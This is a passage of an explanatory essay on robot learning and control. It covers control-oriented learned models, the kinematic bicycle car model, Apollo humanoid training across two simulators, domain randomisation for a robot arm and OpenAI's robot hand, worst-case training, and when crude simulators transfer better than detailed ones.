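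*Value equivalence*, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in the same year, is a weaker standard for a good model. Two models are value-equivalent if they give the same expected immediate reward plus discounted next-state value for every policy and value function in a chosen set. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2022) requires agreement only on the optimal values Q*. In its two-state example, the real transitions are random, but the learned model makes them deterministic and changes the rewards so that Q* stays the same. Gros and Zanon's corrected cost similarly compensates for an error in the dynamics.

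Nikishin and colleagues then train the model directly for how it will be used. They treat the value function as depending on the model's parameters, and use calculus to adjust those parameters until the value function fits real experience. They compared this with ordinary training on a pole-balancing task, using very small neural networks as models. The table shows the mean squared errors in predicting the next state.

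| Units in each hidden layer | Trained to predict | Trained for control | Untrained, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.00001 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

The models trained for control predicted worse than random networks, but the policies learned from them were close to optimal. When the networks were small, these policies did better than those learned from the accurate models. The advantage also appeared when the researchers added irrelevant random numbers to the state, because the ordinary model used its limited capacity to predict them. A simulated running robot gave similar results.

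A model like that is good for one task only. Nobody could use it to check a safety limit or to plan for a new goal, and if conditions changed so that a formerly poor action became the best one, it would give no guidance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* takes a middle course and asks the simulator to be right about the value of every policy in some class. It sets this up as a game,

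min over simulators, max over policies, of | value in reality − value in the simulator |.

One player looks for the policy that the simulator misjudges most, and the other revises the simulator to shrink that gap. Searching all policies directly is resource-intensive. The paper shows that the largest gap is at most a constant times the best score in an easier problem, in which a policy earns reward for reaching states where the simulator predicts the next step badly. The method solves this easier problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, collects real data in those states, and retrains the simulator.

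On five simulated robots, the method cut prediction errors in the hardest regions, such as contacts with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, the error in these regions, where accuracy was needed, fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The ordinary simulators were trained only on the initial data, which contained few of the hard cases, so much of the gain may come from better data rather than the new objective.

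A separate test gave both methods a million steps of experience in the original physics simulator, then trained new policies only in the learned simulators. The policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained with the ordinary method, which gathered its data by pursuing reward, failed on three.

### A crude car model

For cars, engineers can often use a simple model without any of these corrections. The *kinematic bicycle model* merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes the car goes where its wheels point. A modelled car with 2.9 m between its axles and its front wheel turned by 10 degrees follows a circle of about 16.5 m radius at any speed. At high speed, a real car follows a wider circle because its tyres slip. Fuller models include tyre forces, which are harder to measure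 and take longer to compute.

Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, compared the forecast errors of kinematic and dynamic models on data from a real car, then built a predictive controller around the kinematic one. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) compares two planners on a simulated circuit, one using the kinematic model and the other a model that accounts for the forces on the car. The planners strayed from the intended path by similar distances and needed similar computing time, but with obstacles in the way, the kinematic planner sometimes failed to find a plan in time. The paper attributes this to the force-based model's simpler link between the steering and braking commands and the car's future positions, which makes the optimisation easier. A model that leaves out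 more physics is therefore not always quicker to plan with.

*Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) reports a comparison of the crude kinematic model with a detailed vehicle model on curves of different radii. The kinematic model was valid as long as the sideways acceleration stayed below 0.5μg, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravity. On a curve of 50 m radius, that limits the speed to about 56 km/h on a dry road with μ = 1, and about 18 km/h on ice with μ = 0.1. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) notes that the kinematic model's errors grow considerably on faster, winding tracks.

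An MPC designer can include the limit on sideways acceleration as a constraint, so the planner never proposes a manoeuvre that the model can't describe. The cap on stroke frequency did the same for the robotic fish. Setting the limit requires an estimate of μ, and a planner that assumes a dry road will plan to take the icy bend at 56 km/h.

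## A humanoid robot trained in a simple simulator and tested in a detailed one

A car that plans with a bicycle model repeatedly solves an optimisation problem as it drives. Many walking robots instead run a fixed rule, a neural network that has already learned to walk by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator has to be realistic enough for the rule to work on the real machine but easy enough for the network to learn in, and these demands can conflict.

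Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, describe this conflict on Apollo, Apptronik's large humanoid robot. They addressed it with two simulators, a crude one for learning to walk and a detailed one for adapting the walk to the real robot.

### Why a heavy robot struggles to learn

A walking policy usually sets a target angle for each joint, and a fast low-level controller turns the target into a torque:

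torque = K·(target − angle) − D·(speed of the joint).

The joint behaves like a spring of stiffness K with a damper. During training, the program adds random amounts to the targets and reinforces the changes that earn more reward. On a light robot, these changes make the legs stutter. The stutter develops into quick steps, and the robot soon learns to stand and walk.

The joint stiffness K needed to hold a robot up grows in proportion to its weight times its height. If every dimension doubles, the weight grows by a factor of 8 and K must grow by a factor of 16, but the motors get only 8 times stronger because their torque grows with their volume. The same random change of angle then uses twice as large a share of the available torque. The motors spend much of early training at their limits, where different targets produce the same torque, so the program learns little from trying them. Softer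 joints make learning easier, but the resulting policy transfers badly to the real robot.

### The motion carries over, the commands don't

Morgenstein and colleagues train the policy in stages:

1. A first policy learns to walk in a simulator called IsaacLab, using a reduced model of Apollo. The model leaves out the loops of rods that connect some motors to their joints, and also joint friction, delay, and limits on torque and speed. Its joints are soft.
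2. A second network, the *forward model*, learns alongside it. From the same observations it predicts the robot's next pose: the joint angles and speeds, the positions of the body parts, and which feet touch the ground.
3. The engineers freeze the forward model and train a new policy in another simulator, MuJoCo. This version of Apollo has the full linkages and the same stiff joints as the real robot, and engineers have checked it against the hardware. The new policy earns reward for reaching the poses that the forward model predicts.
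4. The new policy runs on the real robot with no further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot* transfer.

The first policy's commands would be useless in MuJoCo, where the same target angle produces a different torque, but its motion is still useful because the legs have the same lengths in both simulators. Older motion-imitation methods need recordings made in advance. The forward model instead supplies a next pose for whatever state the robot is in, which should help after a stumble that no recording contains. It doesn't take a candidate action as input, so it predicts only the pose the first policy would have led to.

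A simulated robot with unlimited torque can learn a walk that real motors can't produce, and the second round of training has to correct this. Engineers who plan motions with explicit models have long worked in the same order, first finding a motion that suits the robot's geometry and then making it physically possible.

Morgenstein and colleagues ran the final policy on the real Apollo, but they report no success rate, number of falls or walking speed, and they don't compare the result with a policy trained in MuJoCo from the start. They show only one measurement, a plot of the forward model's predicted joint positions against the true ones. The scaling argument gives a good reason to expect slow learning in the harder simulator, but I don't think the paper establishes that starting in the easier one works better.

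### Training in thousands of different simulators

Roboticists call the drop in performance from simulation to reality the *sim-to-real gap*. *Domain randomisation* aims to reduce it by varying the simulator's physical parameters μ between training runs, so the policy can't rely on the quirks of any one simulator. The policy is trained to maximise its total reward, averaged over the random draws of μ.

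Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, taught a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters. Each link of the arm weighed between a quarter and four times its normal weight, for example, and the puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. One pass through the training loop goes like this:

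1. Draw a target position and a set of physical parameters.
2. Run the current policy for 100 steps, about four seconds. The masses and friction stay fixed, while the delay and the sensor noise vary from step to step. The reward is 0 at each step where the puck is within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise.
3. Store the run together with its parameters.
4. Pick a stored run. Four times out of five, replace its target with a place the puck actually reached, so that a failed push becomes an example of a successful one.
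5. Update a value network, which estimates future reward. It receives the true parameters as an extra input.
6. Shift the policy towards the actions that the value network rates more highly, and start again.

Only training requires the value network, so it can use the parameters. The policy must work without them because the friction of a real table can't be observed directly.

But the policy can infer some of them from its first few movements, because the masses and friction stay the same throughout a run. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from each step to the next as a memory.

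The canal example shows how much memory can help. Suppose the gate moves either 0.5 or 1.5 cm of water for every centimetre ordered, with equal probability, and keeps the same strength throughout a run. A policy without memory has to order the same fraction of the error for both gates. The best fraction is about 0.87, which gives an average cost of 129. A policy with memory can order 8 cm when the level is 10 cm too high. If the level falls by 4 cm, the gate is the weak one, and ordering 12 cm clears the remaining 6. If it falls by 12 cm, the gate is the strong one, and the policy orders 1.33 cm back. The average cost is 120, compared with 100 for an operator who knew the gate from the start. The first order is the same cautious 80% that Brainard's formula gives for interest rates. The network can learn this deduction in training, without anyone programming it, because runs in which the memory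 helps earn more reward.

The real arm gave these results:

| Policy | Success in varied simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, randomised training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last 8 steps as input, randomised training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomised training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, a single simulator | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Holding the delay constant during training cut the memory policy's success rate on the real robot to 29%, and leaving out sensor noise cut it to 25%. Holding the masses of the arm's links constant did much less harm, with 64% success. The policy also coped with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck, which changed the friction. Peng and colleagues had done little to calibrate the simulator. Presumably, a policy trained this way can only adapt to conditions that resemble some of those it met in simulation.

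Memory helps less reliably in walking. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports that without randomisation, networks with memory earned much more reward in the training simulator but did no better on the real robot. It attributes this to overfitting to the simulator. With randomisation, the networks with memory did best. In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), a memoryless policy with randomised training did best on a real humanoid, but the researchers did not test their recurrent network on it because it might have been too slow.

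### OpenAI's robot hand

In the best-known demonstration of domain randomisation, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy for a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, failed to reach an orientation within 80 seconds, or reached 50 in a row.

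The simulator modelled the hand only roughly. It applied torque directly to the joints, which tendons pull in the real hand, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. The team varied the block's size by 5%, friction by 30% and masses by 50%, and added delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes. The team also kept the hand's touch-sensor readings from the policy, because they would have been hard to simulate.

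| Training | Median successes in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything randomised, with memory | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 |
| No delays, slack or random pushes | 2 |
| Nothing randomised | 0 |
| Everything randomised, without memory | 3 |

Each figure comes from ten trials, and the best policy's results ranged from 1 to 50. Its median in simulation was 50, so a large gap remained. With randomisation, the network needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took 3 years in a single simulator. After five seconds of handling the block, the policy's memory held enough information to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

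A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of ranges. Training starts in one simulator, and the ranges widen as the policy improves. With equal training time, the policy averaged 13.3 block rotations in a row, compared with 2.7 for one trained with ranges chosen by hand. A version with much more training averaged 32.

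The hand learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube by the same method, while ordinary software worked out which turns to make. With sensors inside the cube, the best policy finished a scramble of 26 face turns in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. With cameras alone, it never finished and got halfway in 2 trials. The policy trained with manually chosen ranges never got halfway.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy uses its memory to identify the environment it is in. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When they erased the memory partway through a run, the policy slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

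They also retested the unchanged 2018 policy on the hand. Its average had fallen from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because they had changed the hand and its setup since then.

Later work improved on these results in training speed and range of tasks. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes a fast simulator and reports 37 successes in a row in simulation after 2.5 hours of training. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) used that simulator to repeat the transfer with a different hand. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), robot hands trained in simulation can now turn unfamiliar shapes while facing downwards, and pairs of hands can twist the lids off bottles they have never handled.

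Turning a cube in the hand is still hard, though. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the best policy averaged 2.0 consecutive successes on a real hand of another make. *SERNF* (2026) reports a sim-to-real gap large enough that the researchers continued training on the real hand for seven 15-minute rounds.

### Training on the worst draws

Averaging over simulators can produce a policy that does well in most of them and falls over in the rest. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses a softened version of the monopolist's worst-case choice. In each round, the program draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates it using only the runs with the lowest scores. For the first 100 rounds it uses all the runs, because the policy needs some good runs to build on, and learning is unstable if it starts with only the worst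 ones.

The test used a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward, with varying body mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. The 10th percentile in the table is the score that the policy beats in 90% of cases.

| Runs used for training | Average score | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
| All draws | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 |
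| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on the worst tenth lowered the average score by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst twentieth instead lowered both. Most of the gain in the average came from training on many simulators. The certainty-equivalent policy, trained on average parameters, did badly even when the body mass differed slightly from the one in training.

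The method also helped with errors in parameters that were not varied in training. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the body mass and varied only the other parameters, the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when they varied mass too. When the test robot lay far outside the original training range, they used data from its runs to shift the range towards it, and found a good policy after 11 runs. Learning from scratch on that robot would have taken more than 20,000 runs.

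All of these robots were simulated. The worst draws may simply be the hardest simulators, where every policy scores badly. The worst-case interest-rate rule had this problem when it concentrated on the most volatile economy.

Morgenstein and colleagues say that too much randomisation makes policies overcautious, and that teams have largely replaced it with careful measurement of the robot. That may be true for big humanoids, but not for hands. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still widens its randomisation ranges automatically, as OpenAI did, and *DexMimicAnything* (2026) draws the hand's friction from a range of 0.2 to 1.0.

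### When the cruder simulator wins

The evidence on how detailed a simulator should be looks contradictory. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings. They trained some in a simulator that modelled the legs and their contact with the floor, and others in a simulator without legs, which moved the robot to wherever its commanded velocity would take it in one second. On a real Spot robot in an office lobby, the policies from the legless simulator reached the goal in all 15 runs, while policies from two versions of the detailed simulator reached it in 40% and 67% of runs.

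*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) reports a similar result for a robot that swings a tool held between its fingers to a new angle. Policies trained in a simulator built from a few equations, with 10% noise in the friction and up to 10% random delay, succeeded in about 93% of trials with one tool and 83% with another. Policies trained in a respected high-fidelity simulator failed completely.

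Xu and Tran's pendulum results suggest the opposite. In the laboratory, the controller trained on the textbook model let the pendulum fall or ran off the track in three of five runs, and shook constantly in the other two. The controller trained on the detailed model kept the pendulum up even after taps that tilted it by about 14 degrees.

| Experiment | Missing from the simple simulator | What the policy controls | Better on the real robot |
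|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Legs and contact with the floor | Walking velocity, once a second | Simple |
| Antonova and Cruciani | Most of the arm | Arm acceleration and finger grip | Simple |
| Xu and Tran | Friction and some rotational energy | Motor voltage | Detailed |

I think the main difference is whether something else corrects the errors caused by what the simulator leaves out. Spot's maker supplies a controller that keeps the robot on its feet and follows velocity commands. The navigation policy sends commands to that controller, so it doesn't have to balance the robot. The pendulum policy sets the voltage itself, so the physics missing from its model is part of the loop it has to keep stable.

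Friction was also a sizable omission. By Xu and Tran's figures, it supplies about 40% of the drag on the cart, and the motor's own resistance to turning supplies the rest. It had looked safe to ignore when they studied the system without a controller. With the controller from the textbook model, cart friction was the fifth most influential of 12 parameters, and with the other controller it was ninth. They conclude that it may be one of the main reasons for the failure, but they also simplified other things, and the experiment can't separate the effects. In the detailed simulator, the textbook controller succeeded from 20% of the starting states they tried, and the other from 57%.

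A detailed simulator can also be wrong in ways that matter. The one that Antonova and Cruciani rejected modeled the robot as carrying out commands almost instantly and precisely, which their real robot didn't. Truong and colleagues couldn't copy Spot's own leg controller because the maker keeps it secret, so their detailed simulator used a different one, and the policies overfitted to it. One of those policies succeeded in 20% of runs in simulation and 67% in reality, so simulated results could be too low as well as too high.

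The crude simulator also had the advantage of speed. In a comparison on another four-legged robot, it produced about 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven. Truong and colleagues accept that low-level walking and handling objects need realistic physics. The Apollo method is consistent with that view, because the policy that commands the joints finishes its training in the detailed simulator.

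### Does the robot plan at all?

Once trained, a policy like the hand's turns recent observations into an action without comparing possible futures. During training, the program works out what to do by trying millions of actions in the simulator and keeping what works. So the crude simulator is a planning model only in the sense that the robotic fish's simulator was. Apollo's forward model does make predictions, but they are used to train the second policy.

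The memory complicates this a little. It holds information about the world, such as the size of the block, and the policy uses that information to choose its actions. But knowing the block's size is not the same as predicting what will happen if a finger moves.

A model predictive controller can use a new goal or limit as soon as an engineer adds it to the cost or constraints. A trained policy works only for the goals it was trained on, but it computes actions quickly, and its training can include effects too complicated for a planner to handle in real time.

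*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to combine the two. Most large robot models that take camera images and spoken or written instructions turn these directly into actions. Lu and colleagues call such models mainly reactive, which is a weakness when an action that looks sensible now makes a later step impossible. *World-action models* predict the future scene together with the actions, or predict the scene first and then infer the actions that lead to it. Lu and colleagues warn that the robot may not be able to bring about a predicted future, even if it looks realistic.

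### Learned simulators and transfer in 2026

Several groups now replace the hardest part of the simulator with a neural network. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) does this for a robot with air-driven muscles, which are hard to model. Several networks learn from recordings how the muscles respond, and the policy trains in a simulator that uses these networks. The policy loses reward wherever the networks disagree, which discourages it from exploiting errors in the model. The policies played table tennis and caught a ball in a cup on the real robot. At table tennis, the policy performed as well as one trained on the real robot and needed much less real data.

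*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead changes the robot to suit the simulator. It adds control to each real motor so that the motor behaves like the simple equation used in training. Policies trained only on that equation then drove a wheeled-legged robot over a slope and made a humanoid walk.

Success rates on real robots vary widely with the task. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid trained without real data walked to objects and picked them up in 73.3% of trials. With one alternative network for processing the camera images, the success rate was 42% in simulation and 0% on the real robot. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports 21 successes in 24 trials for a pair of arms. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports only 35% for a world-action model trained entirely on simulated demonstrations,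 although this beat a standard method given 10 or 50 real demonstrations per task.

Randomisation still helps with these newer models. In *AffordSim* (2026), the strongest model put a banana on a plate in 5 of 10 real trials when training varied the background, the object's position and the lighting, but in 1 of 10 when the position stayed fixed. Ten trials are too few to draw conclusions from smaller differences, and many comparisons in this field use samples of that size.

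Simulation can still rank policies correctly. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran five policies in simulation and on a real arm, and the ranking was the same in both. In simulation, the best policy solved 10 tasks that the runner-up failed, and failed 2 that the runner-up solved. On the real arm the figures were 10 and 5, a difference that could easily be chance.
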